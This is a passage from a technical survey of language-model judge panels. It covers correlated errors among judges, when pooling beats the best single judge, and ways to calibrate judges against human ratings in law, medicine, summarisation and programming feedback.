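| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On MNLI the panel beat its best member by two items in 1,000, a difference that Kohli's method of breaking ties could explain. On the other datasets the best member clearly outperformed the panel. The panel provides few effective votes because the judges' errors are correlated, with an average correlation of 0.391 on MNLI. Some of this correlation comes from the items, since people disagree about them too. By the same measure, ten people drawn at random would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, still about twice as many as the nine judges provide.

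Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less reliable. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was correct on 290 of them (90.9%). If the judges' errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong. A unanimous label was still more likely to be correct than a disputed one, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge dissented.

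*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports a similar result for rubric grading. It covers nine sets of human-rated outputs, including chemistry answers, essays and dialogues. The median verdict of several judges did not do significantly better than the most accurate single judge on any of the nine sets.

### Knowing which member is best

A developer has to identify the best member before using it. Kohli identified it from the correct answers to the same items used in the comparison. This gives the best member a small advantage, because the top score among nine is partly luck. But luck can't explain the 6.5-point gap on SNLI, where the standard error of the best member's accuracy is only about 1.2 points.

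The best judge on one dataset may not be the best on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate of the nine on SNLI, but on MNLI, a very similar task, it was right on only 68.3% of items, behind Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Maverick. The whole panel was right on 72.0%, so a developer who had chosen Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its SNLI results would have done better on MNLI with the panel. The members' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points on average. The best member also varied in the experiment by Verga and colleagues, where Claude 3 Haiku did best on two sets of questions and Command R on the third.

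A panel therefore protects a developer who has no human labels from choosing a bad judge, as averaging did in the study of film recommendations. But the developer gives up the accuracy that the best judge would have added, which ranged from nothing on MNLI to 6.5 points on SNLI.

### When the members are about equally good

The largest gains by a panel over its best member come from a study of German law exams, separate from the one by Nagl and colleagues. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 27 models mark students' case solutions on the German scale from 0 to 18 points. The solutions were 71 take-home papers in criminal law and 16 papers from a mock exam in public law. The researchers also formed two panels, each of three open-weight models, one with larger models and one with smaller ones. They used the median of the members' marks as the panel's mark. The table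 shows quadratic weighted kappa with the human graders when the models had both a rubric and a sample solution.

| Panel and exam | Members alone | Panel | Panel minus best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models, public law | 0.785, 0.787, 0.790 | 0.881 | +0.091 |
| Smaller models, criminal law | 0.282, 0.306, 0.336 | 0.365 | +0.029 |
| Larger models, criminal law | 0.277, 0.347, 0.453 | 0.467 | +0.014 |
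| Smaller models, public law | 0.506, 0.712, 0.789 | 0.767 | −0.022 |

Pooling helped most when the three members were almost equally good, and it lowered agreement when one was far behind the others. The 2024 panel fits this pattern. Its members performed most similarly on Natural Questions, where the panel improved most on its best member, and least similarly on HotpotQA, where it did worse than its best member. We would expect this from voting, because two weaker judges can outvote a stronger one. However, there are only seven comparisons, and the members' errors may also have been more alike in some cases than in others.

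Al Zubaer and colleagues report a larger gain, of 0.15, for the smaller models in criminal law when they took the lowest of the three marks instead of the median, which gave a kappa of 0.488. This probably worked because the models tended to be too generous. The larger panel's median mark in criminal law was at least two points too high on 54% of papers. Taking the lowest mark offsets leniency that all the members share, but it would make a panel's marks less accurate if its members were already too harsh, like the judges that marked student data science projects up to 48 points too low.

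The gains might be smaller elsewhere. The researchers picked the panels' members by their performance on these same papers and tried both pooling rules on them. They call the agreement figures for the public-law exam preliminary because it had only 16 papers. The gains also largely disappeared when the models received neither the rubric nor the sample solution, because most members' marks were then almost unrelated to the human ones.

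GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did better than both panels on both exams. GPT-5's kappa was 0.599 in criminal law and 0.911 in public law. In public law, the panel of larger models beat the other 25 single models. *GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of German legal writing, therefore overstates the result when it describes pooled models as following the examiners more closely than any single model. If a university has to keep exam papers on its own computers, however, it can't use GPT-5, and a panel of open-weight models can be the best choice.

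### Adding judges and exchanging them

Li and colleagues tested whether a panel much larger than Kohli's nine judges would provide more than about two effective votes. They used 32 models from ten developers on the same three language datasets. By Kohli's measure, the 32 judges provided 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine on each dataset. This gives no sign that adding judges helps, but it doesn't show that adding them does harm, because the two panels contained different models.

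Li and colleagues also asked how many human raters the panel was equivalent to. Their target was the full distribution of the 100 human labels on each item, not only the most common label. Labels from a few people drawn at random for each item can be used to estimate that distribution, and the error shrinks as more people are drawn. The panel's error-matched size is the number of people whose error would equal the panel's. Its diversity-matched size is the number of people whose departures from the full distribution would be as varied as the judges' departures.

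| Human-equivalent size of 32 judges | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched on diversity | 4.2 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Matched on error | 2.3 | 3.8 | 3.4 |

The two sizes differ because varied errors don't necessarily cancel. The diversity measure depends on the average *squared* correlation between judges, while the error of the judges' average score depends on the average correlation and on how large each judge's errors are. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as in this example of two panels, each with four judges whose errors are equally large. In one panel, the judges form two independent pairs of identical models. In the other, every two judges have a correlation of 0.5.

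| | Two identical pairs | All correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average squared correlation | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Diversity | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Effective votes | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The second panel is more diverse, but its average is less accurate. Li and colleagues constructed an example with these values. A judge whose labels are far from the human ones can have a similar effect, because it adds both variety and error. A developer who wants accurate verdicts should therefore not choose judges by diversity alone.

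More judges of the same kind would add very little. Li and colleagues project that an unlimited number would raise the error-matched sizes only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

Replacing members improved panels more than adding members. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and tried every exchange of one or two members for others in the pool. They tested both panel sizes on the three language datasets and on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In all eight cases, some exchange improved both the panel's accuracy and its diversity. When they chose the most diverse panel among those that were more accurate than the original, diversity rose by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. These panels also reproduced the spread of human labels better, with error-matched sizes 11% to 33% higher.

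The judges removed from these panels ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The strong judges could be replaced because others on the panel made the same mistakes. However, Li and colleagues chose and tested the panels on the same 1,000 items, so a gain of 0.1 points is a single item, and each search covered between 3,600 and 6,500 candidates. The accuracy gains would probably shrink on new items, but the diversity gains are large enough that much of them should remain.

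Kohli found similar redundancy among the nine judges. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which shared many errors with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points (interval 0.1 to 2.6). Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the number of effective votes to 1.93. Seven judges would be expected to provide slightly fewer effective votes than nine, but the figure also implies that the average correlation between judges rose from 0.39 to 0.44, even though each judge now came from a different family.

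Prompting the same models differently didn't make them more independent either. In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels barely changed the correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Li and colleagues replaced one judge's answers at a time with those the same model gave when the options were in a different order. In 37 of 91 such tests, the panel's errors became more alike.

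### Mistakes that different kinds of judge share

Judges built differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tests this with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The ordinary judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) reason before they answer and cost between 16 and 357 times as much.

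The study collected the 84 wrong verdicts on graded scales that each decision model was most confident about. The ordinary judges' verdicts repeated the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases for Jev's errors and 86.5% for Decider's. Independent errors would have produced repeats in 50.3% and 47.9% of cases, after allowing for any tendency of a judge to give a particular wrong score on a given criterion. More expensive models from the same three developers repeated the errors nearly as often, at 94.8% and 79.8%.

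Human disagreement may explain part of this. Of Jev's 84 confident errors, 72 came from datasets with several human raters, and the raters disagreed on 62 of those. Some of them may have given the same answer that was counted as Jev's error. But the repeats also occurred on items where all the raters agreed.

Shared errors limit the benefit of using the two kinds of judge in sequence, where the cheap model decides the items it is confident about and passes the rest to an ordinary judge. The sequence can beat the ordinary judge only on items that the cheap model gets right and the ordinary judge gets wrong. With the three cheaper ordinary judges, the largest gain over the best single judge was 2.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen on the test items. On most of the datasets, however, the sequence matched the best ordinary judge for less than half the cost.

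### What a reference changes

Judges may also fail on the same items because they all lack the relevant knowledge. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) studied this with three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B). They made false versions of true claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER by changing a number or a name. The judges first had to classify each claim as true or false without outside evidence.

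The judges tended to miss the same false claims, with average correlations of 0.402 for changed numbers and 0.368 for changed names. Zhou and Lin also looked at only the false claims that GPT-4o had caught, to exclude those that were too hard to check. All three judges accepted 15.9% of these claims when a number had been changed, 3.13 times as many as independent errors would produce. They all accepted 3.1% when a name had been changed, 18.13 times the independent rate. The multiple is larger for names only because independent errors would almost never lead all three judges to accept the same changed name.

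Zhou and Lin then gave the same judges a trusted passage to check each claim against. The table shows the results for claims about numbers.

| Rule for accepting a claim | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, no reference | 42.7% | 58.1% |
| All three judges, no reference | 20.1% | 27.3% |
| Majority, with reference | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Requiring unanimity halved the share of false claims accepted, but it also rejected most of the true ones. Giving the judges the reference passage eliminated both kinds of error. This test was easy because each false claim differed from a true one by a single detail that the passage directly contradicted. Another test used 190 false scientific claims that were not made by editing the reference. The three judges unanimously accepted 10 of these claims without the published abstract and none with it, but their remaining individual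 errors still had a correlation of 0.108.

Using larger models did not make up for the lack of a reference. A panel of three models with 27 to 72 billion parameters, judging the scientific claims from their own knowledge, unanimously accepted 21 of the 190, whereas the panel of small models had accepted 10.

A reference can also mislead judges. Zhou and Lin included claims that contradict themselves, which a careful reader can reject without looking anything up. The small panel accepted 1.3% of these without a reference and 13.8% with one. Perhaps the judges compared each claim with the passage without checking whether the claim contradicted itself.

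These results help explain why the panels of 2024 and 2026 performed so differently. Verga and colleagues gave their judges a reference answer, so the models didn't need to know the facts, and many of their remaining errors may have been slips by single models, which a vote can correct. Kohli's judges had no reference, and many of the items had no answer that people agreed on. Verga and colleagues didn't measure the correlation between their judges' errors, so this explanation is plausible but untested. A reference also leaves a panel less room to improve on a single judge. On TriviaQA the three small models had kappas of 0.86 to 0.90 on their own, and pooling them raised kappa by only 0.004 over the best one.

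### Weights without human labels

Kohli also tested weighted votes, using the correct answers to estimate each judge's accuracy. Weighting by accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2% on MNLI and made no difference on the other three datasets. A rule that also accounted for correlations between judges closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that the judges' shared errors limit the panel and that no weighting can overcome this.

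The test of accuracy weights doesn't support such a strong conclusion. On MNLI the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%. If each judge's weight equals its accuracy, any five judges outweigh the other four, so weighting can change little except how ties are settled. Giving all the weight to the best judge, an extreme form of weighting, would have added 6.5 points on SNLI.

These weights came from correct answers, which a developer may not have. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, estimate each judge's reliability from the judges' comparisons alone. Their method, BT-σ, extends the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise comparisons into a ranking. Each item i has an unknown quality sᵢ, and the probability that judge k prefers item i to item j is

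P(k prefers i to j) = σ((sᵢ − sⱼ) / dₖ)

where σ is the logistic function and dₖ describes the judge. A small dₖ means that the judge's preferences respond sharply to differences in quality. If one summary is a full unit better than another, a judge with d = 0.5 should prefer it with a probability of 88%, and a judge with d = 2 with a probability of only 62%. The method finds the qualities and the values of dₖ that best fit all the comparisons together. In that fit, each judge's comparisons count in proportion to 1/dₖ, so the first judge has four times the influence of the second.

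dₖ is informative only when several judges compare the same items and report how sure they are. With a single judge, halving dₖ has the same effect as doubling all the differences in quality, so we couldn't tell the two apart.

On benchmarks of generated text, such as news summaries, BT-σ agreed with human ratings better than plain averaging did, and better than a method that uses human labels to adjust each judge's confidence. The estimated values of dₖ were closely related to how often a judge gave contradictory preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Qian and colleagues therefore interpret BT-σ as giving more weight to reliable judges.

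A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer text never contradicts itself in this way. If it is the only judge with this bias, its preferences will fit the shared ranking badly and BT-σ will reduce its influence. But if most of the panel shares the bias, the judges with the strongest length bias may get the most weight.

*CARE* (2026) addresses this problem by treating the judges' scores as the result of both the output's quality and other features that influence several judges at once, such as length, style or readability, and tries to separate the two. The paper reports more accurate combined scores than majority voting, plain averaging and two methods that estimate the judges' reliability. Kohli cites a reduction in error of up to 25%, but did not test CARE and expects such methods to meet the same limit as other weightings. Quality can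 be separated from length only if the judges differ in how strongly they respond to each. Even then, one cannot tell from the scores alone which of the two factors is quality.

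## Experiments that fit judges to human ratings

Developers can use human ratings to correct a judge's average score. They can also use them to adjust individual scores to match the ones people would give, which is harder.

A developer can put human-rated examples in the judge's prompt, convert each judge score into the human score that usually goes with it, predict the human score from several rubric scores, or learn how much weight to give each judge on a panel. These methods correct different errors, and some need far more ratings than others.

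### Rated examples in the prompt

The simplest method is to show the judge a few graded outputs before it grades a new one. This had mixed results. An example from the same user helped GPT-4 in the experiments on film explanations, but agreement stayed very low in those on health advice in Indian languages.

The choice of examples may affect a judge's scores. If nine out of ten examples earned the top score, the judge may become more likely to give that score. *InstaJudge*, by Jang and Silavong, offers a way to sample examples that preserves the distribution of the human ratings.

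Human ratings can also guide the instructions given to a judge. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (2023) describes a method that has GPT-4 draft scoring criteria from rated examples, then keeps the drafts whose scores agree best with expert ratings. Correlation with experts rose over a GPT-4 baseline by 7.3% on one set of news summaries and by about 10% on another. But the baseline had no scoring criteria, so some of the gain may come from having any criteria, not from fitting them to ratings.

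### Converting judge scores to human scores

A fitted map adjusts a judge's scores without changing the judge itself. The simplest map is a straight line, which needs only a slope and an intercept. It can correct the scores of a judge that is always a point too harsh, or one that uses only the middle of the scale.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It averages the human scores for the outputs at each judge score, then merges neighbouring groups wherever a higher judge score has a lower human average. In this example, the judge gave a 2 to as many outputs as it gave a 3.

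| Judge's score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Fitted score | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 4.7 |

A new output that the judge scores 2 now gets 3.0. The map never reverses the order of two outputs, so it can correct a judge's severity but not a pair that the judge ranked in the wrong order.

Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, compared language-model judges with medical specialists at a public hospital in South Africa. Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 patients' records and agreed on a diagnosis for each patient. They then scored a language model's diagnosis against their own, giving separate scores from 1 to 5 for the diagnosis, the alternatives considered at admission, the clinical reasoning and the patient's safety. They also scored 30 diagnoses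 by ward doctors. Three judges from different developers (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) scored the same diagnoses, using the specialists' diagnosis as the reference answer, and the researchers averaged the three judges' scores.

The agreement figures come from a companion paper, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026). A second group of specialists rescored 30 of the diagnoses, which gives a human comparison for the judges. The table shows how well the judges and the second group each agreed with the original specialists.

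| Quality | Judges, rank correlation | Second group, rank correlation | Judges, weighted kappa | Second group, weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Alternatives considered | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The judges did much better than the second group at putting diagnoses in the right order, but only slightly better on kappa, because their scores were about a point too low. The size of their lead is uncertain because, with 30 cases, the standard error of a correlation of 0.40 is about 0.16.

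Rouillard and colleagues then fitted 12 isotonic maps, one for each pairing of judge and quality, to the 330 expert scores. On held-out fifths of the data, the maps greatly reduced the average offset and the typical error. Kappa improved on some qualities and stayed about the same on others, and the rank correlations didn't change significantly. Calibrating the average of the three judges worked about as well as calibrating each one. The judges' ranking of eight diagnosing systems was already close to the specialists' (Kendall's tau of 0.78), and calibration barely changed the agreement (0.82).

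Calibration also narrowed the spread of scores. On a composite of three qualities, GPT-5.1's lead over the ward doctors shrank from 0.85 points to 0.44. Bassett and colleagues attribute this to the scale's maximum of 5, since the maps raised nearly every score. The method itself also contributes, because a fitted score is an average of human scores, and when judges and people agree only moderately, those averages all lie fairly close to the overall mean.

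Calibration makes extreme scores rare. Before calibration, 22% of the ward doctors' diagnoses had a composite score below 2. Afterwards, fewer than 2% scored below 2.5. A developer who uses low scores to flag dangerous outputs would need to choose a new threshold after calibrating.

A map can do even less for pass/fail verdicts, because it can only attach one probability to "pass" and another to "fail". It can't distinguish a doubtful pass from a clear one unless the judge reports a finer score. Human ratings can still help a developer choose the judge. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five judges with 6,853 physician verdicts from HealthBench. GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did, while the largest open models marked them as met more often than the physicians did. The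 lenient judges agreed almost perfectly with physicians on criteria the physicians marked as met, but very poorly on those the physicians marked as unmet.

### Predicting human scores from several rubric scores

Regression on several rubric scores can rank outputs differently from the judge's overall score. Suppose a judge gives two summaries an overall score of 4, but gives the first 5 for coherence and 3 for fluency, and the second 3 for coherence and 5 for fluency. Any function of the overall score alone gives both summaries the same value. If the human raters cared mostly about coherence, a regression fitted to their ratings can give coherence more weight and rank the first summary higher.

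*SAJA* (Kola, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gets all the rubric scores from the judge in a single call and trains a small statistical model to predict the human score from them. The method typically needs 100 to 500 human ratings. The table shows the results on SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 news summaries.

| Method | Spearman's rho | Pearson's r | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own score | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.46 |
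| Map from one score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Regression on several scores | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The one-score map removed nearly two-thirds of the error but did not improve the ranking, while the regression reduced the error and improved the ranking. Individual experts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other and 0.76 with the consensus of the other experts, so the fitted judge came close to an expert on this benchmark. A small open model fitted in the same way reached 0.70, well above the 0.60 that GPT-4.1 scored without fitting.

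The gain may arise partly because a single score omits some of the information the judge model has about a text, as Haldar and colleagues found for fluency. Asking for more detail also helped in another of Kola and colleagues' experiments, on a set of conversations. The rank correlation was 0.28 when the regression used only the judge's preferred answer to each rubric question, and 0.36 when the judge also gave its second choice. Using the model's full probabilities, which many commercial providers don't reveal, gave 0.37.

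The regression did not help everywhere. On pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, accuracy rose from 78% to 86%. But the area under the curve, which measures how well a judge's confidence separates the two possible verdicts, was lower than with a one-score map (0.82 versus 0.88). When the judges sorted conversations into good and bad, F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.62, but accuracy fell from 65% to 61%.

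The number of ratings needed also varied by dataset. On the summaries, a fifth of the training ratings gave a Pearson correlation of 0.78, close to the 0.81 from all of them. On MT-Bench, a fifth gave an area under the curve of 0.46, no better than guessing, and half gave 0.75. The MT-Bench regression may have needed more data because it had 14 inputs, seven scores for each of the two answers.

Developers could instead use their ratings to tune the prompt. On about 1,000 in-house examples, the regression beat an automatically optimised prompt by 5.7 F1 points. The data are confidential, so it's hard to know how far this result would apply to other tasks.

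### Weighting a panel with limited ratings

A weighted sum of seven judges' scores needs eight numbers, one for each judge and a constant. A lookup table instead predicts the average human score for each exact pattern of judges' scores. It can capture any relation between the judges' scores, but seven judges on a five-point scale can produce 5⁷ = 78,125 patterns. Even if each judge can only choose answer A, answer B or a tie, there are 2,187. Most patterns will not appear in a set of a few hundred ratings, and for those the table can only predict the overall average.

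Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared simple weighting with the table of patterns on four benchmarks, using six small open models and DeepSeek V4 Flash as judges. They varied the number of ratings used for fitting from 20 to 800, which gave 20 comparisons, and used separate ratings to choose which judges to keep. Simple weighting had the lower error in 16 comparisons, and in 11 of those the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The table of patterns had slightly lower error in the other four, but each difference was within the margin of error.

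The next table gives the mean squared error when the most human ratings were available for fitting. Human preferences count as 0 or 1, and SummEval's coherence ratings run from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Best single judge | Plain average, rescaled | Simple weighting | Table of patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| LLMBar | 0.219 | 0.245 | 0.183 | 0.204 |
| SummEval | 0.045 | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
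| Arena100K | 0.234 | 0.231 | 0.232 | 0.231 |

On the three benchmarks with pairs of answers, always predicting a 50% chance would give an error of 0.25. The judges' scores therefore do little to predict the user votes in Arena100K, however the scores are combined. An error of 0.044 on SummEval means predictions are typically off by about 0.8 points on the original five-point scale.

Learned weights made a large difference only on LLMBar, which tests whether judges prefer the answer that follows the instructions. The plain average was almost useless there, presumably because several judges were poor. A method that estimated the judges' reliability mainly from their agreement with each other reached only 0.238. Identifying the reliable judges required human ratings. On SummEval and Arena100K, the whole panel barely improved on the best single judge.

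The number of ratings needed depends on the benchmark. On RewardBench, simple weighting did as well with 50 fitting ratings as with 800. On SummEval, its error fell from 0.051 with 32 ratings to 0.044 with 512, then levelled off. On LLMBar, the error was still falling at 300 ratings.

These counts leave out another 200 to 600 ratings that Zhu and colleagues used to rank the judges and choose among the candidate methods. On the three pairwise benchmarks, the counts include each human preference twice, once for each order of the answers, so the number of separate human verdicts there was about half as large. As a default, the researchers suggest using a quarter of the ratings to rank judges, half to fit the weights and a quarter to choose the method.

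The table of patterns clearly outperformed weighting only on data the researchers constructed. In one test, the correct label depended on whether an odd or even number of the six judges gave a certain verdict, a rule that no set of weights can express. The table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough ratings to cover every pattern. On the real benchmarks, adding interactions between pairs of judges to the weighting improved results very little.

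### Feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues' study of 14 lenient judges gives the clearest comparison between voting rules and a fitted correction. They had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had the same models mark every comment as valid or invalid. People had already checked GPT-4's comments for an earlier dataset, and the researchers had people check the comments from five more models, which took about 200 person-hours. These six models produced 5,973 comments, and people marked about 92% of them as valid.

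The aim was to estimate what share of each system's comments were valid. "Error" here is the gap, in percentage points, between that estimate and the share that people judged valid. It doesn't measure how often the judges were right about individual comments.

| Method | Error | How the error is summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 | Largest across six systems |
| Majority of 14 judges | 14.8 | Largest across six systems |
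| Majority, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 | Largest across six systems |
| Reject on four fail votes, after the same repair | 2.8 | Largest across six systems |
| Regression fitted to five rated systems | 1.2 | Average over six runs, each testing one new system |

The two largest errors came from passing too few comments. The worst single judge passed 75.2% of one system's comments, while people passed 92.8%. People rejected at most 13.5% of any system's comments, so a judge could overestimate the pass rate by no more than 13.5 points. The majority's error of 14.8 points must therefore also have been an underestimate. The majority rule required eight pass votes, so good comments could fall short when verdicts were missing. Repairing the format of the verdicts removed two-thirds of the error.

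Rejecting a comment on four fail votes gave a close estimate of the overall share of valid comments because wrong rejections and wrong passes nearly cancelled. The rule passed 95.5% of valid comments but caught only 30.9% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 comments, 76 of them invalid, it would wrongly reject about 42 and wrongly pass about 53, so the estimated share of valid comments would be 93.5% instead of 92.4%. The researchers chose the threshold of four on the same rated comments they used to measure the error.

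The regression uses the standard formula that relates a pass rate to a judge's sensitivity and specificity. Fourteen judges grading 14 systems give 196 observed pass rates. From these, the method estimates each system's true pass rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity, 42 unknowns in all. It fits values to the observed pass rates, with a penalty for departing from the values known from human ratings. The penalty is heaviest for specificity, where the judges were weakest.

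Without human ratings, the regression had an error of 15.8 points. With ratings for one system, its error matched the veto's, and with ratings for five, it fell to 1.2 points.

That figure isn't directly comparable with the veto's 2.8, because one is an average error and the other is the largest of six errors. It also looks less impressive when compared with a guess that uses no judges. Predicting that a new system's pass rate will equal the average of the other five gives an average error of 2.3 points, though the error for GPT-4, the weakest system, is 7 points.

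The regression also needs a lot of human work. Each run used roughly 5,000 ratings, which took about two and a half minutes each. By the usual sampling formula, people could estimate a new system's pass rate just as accurately by checking about 300 randomly chosen comments from it. The larger set would save work only after about 17 new systems, provided the judges' error rates stayed the same.

### Corrections that differ between groups

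Applying the same correction to all outputs can't fix a judge that overrates only long answers. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents CaLLM, which corrects different groups of outputs separately. Suppose a judge's confidence that people will prefer the first of two answers is 70%. If people chose the first answer in only 55% of similar cases where it was much longer, the corrected confidence for those cases should be 55%. For cases where it was shorter, the corrected confidence might be 80%.

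Nobody can list every group in advance, so CaLLM converts both answers into numerical representations of their content and searches the difference between those representations for patterns in the judge's errors. If such a pattern shows up there, the method can correct it even if nobody has identified the group. A developer can also name known groups, such as pairs in which one answer comes from the judge's own model family.

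The experiments used five sets of human or reference preferences, with 709 to 73,900 comparisons each. They fitted the correction on four-fifths of each set and tested it on the rest, in rotation, without splitting comparisons with the same prompt between the two. The correction raised the judge's accuracy by about 4.6 percentage points on average, and from 63% to 69% on the largest set, which concerns safety. On MT-Bench, the smallest set, the corrected judge reached 81%, the same as the best of the other methods.

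CaLLM reduced bias more sharply than it raised accuracy. In the typical dataset, the error linked to an answer's position fell by 64%, to its length by 60% and to model family by 46%. Some of the rival methods used no human ratings, which made their task harder. But CaLLM also reduced these errors more than ordinary maps fitted to the same ratings did. Naming the known groups reduced the length error by about another third.

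The method works best with many ratings. After correction, position error was still 13.4% on MT-Bench, which had about 570 comparisons for fitting. It was 2.8% on the safety set, which had about 59,000. Naming the groups lowered the MT-Bench error only to 12.5%.

"Bias" in these results means a consistent difference from the human labels. If human raters prefer an answer because it is longer, CaLLM will fit the judge to that preference too.

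### Missing knowledge, new outputs and poor ratings

No correction can recover information that the judges' scores don't contain. In the study of student programs, the 14 judges unanimously passed more than a quarter of the invalid comments. They also unanimously passed many valid ones, so no weighting or mapping of the verdicts could separate the two groups.

The hospital judges tended to make the same mistakes. For eight diagnoses that the specialists considered dangerous, at least one judge gave a much safer rating. At least two of the three judges made the mistake in five of those cases, and averaging the three scores still left four mistakes. In one case, the specialists were worried about the treatment of a stroke in a young patient. The prompt didn't include the patient's age, so calibration couldn't have helped, though adding the age might have.

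Rouillard and colleagues report that the second group of specialists made such errors in 16.7% of dangerous cases, compared with 4.2% for the averaged judges. But the second group had seen only two of the cases in which anyone made this mistake, so its error rate is based on at most 12 dangerous cases.

The hospital study and CaLLM tested their corrections on random parts of the same data, so their results don't show whether the corrections would work on a new kind of output. Jain and colleagues ran a harder test by holding out a whole system, but they had to assume that each judge's error rates are the same for every system, and their figures suggest that the rates differ. If the four-vote rule's error rates had been the same for GPT-4's comments as for other systems', the rule would have overestimated GPT-4's pass rate by about 5 points, but its largest error for any system was 2.8 points.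 The judges were probably stricter with GPT-4's comments. Similarly, *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* warns that the method may not protect groups that are missing from the calibration data.

The human ratings can be wrong too. In another of the eight hospital cases, the specialists gave a low safety score because they thought the model had missed tuberculosis, which it had listed. Bassett and colleagues also had senior specialists reconsider the 20 cases on which the models and the original specialists disagreed most. Nine of the ten models scored higher than the original specialists when measured against the senior specialists' diagnoses. These were unusual cases, and the senior specialists had seen both sides' answers, but the result suggests that some of the reference diagnoses were mistaken, and a judge calibrated on those would learn to mark correct answers down.

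Even careful raters may be measuring something different from what the developer wants. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with two groups who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they weren't answering at random. They seem to have been judging by a different standard, since the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the judge's scores did. Making the judge model 64 times larger didn't close the gap.

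Fitting the judge to the crowdworkers' ratings would therefore make it agree less with the experts. Pooling the two groups carries a similar risk. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a statistical model that separates each rater's severity and use of the scale from the quality of the summary. This is a sensible way to handle a strict expert and a lenient one, but the paper's main human analysis includes all eight raters, and adjusting for severity can't reconcile raters who rank the summaries differently.

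## Tests for accepting a judge and rules for sending items back to people

Human ratings can also help a developer decide whether to use a judge and which of its verdicts a person should replace. Such tests can't be more reliable than the ratings they are based on.

### Gathering the human ratings

The simplest way to test a judge is on a random sample of outputs, because its agreement with people on the sample estimates its agreement on the rest. But a random sample may contain too few bad outputs to show whether the judge can spot them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a judge helped decide whether citations written by language models were real. The researchers had required at least 90% agreement with hand-checked labels, and the judge and an automatic checker together reached 96%. But a judge that always answered "real" might have done as well on that sample, so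 the researchers drew a new sample from each group of verdicts and weighted the results by group size. Accuracy was 71.9%, compared with 54.6% for a baseline.

High agreement can also hide a failure to find rare items. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested judges on pairs of sentences from a grammar benchmark. The judges agreed with the majority of human raters on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs. Only 5.5% of the pairs deserved a flag, so a judge that never flagged any would have reached 94.5%. The judges found 9% to 20% of the pairs that deserved a flag, while a single person found 47%.

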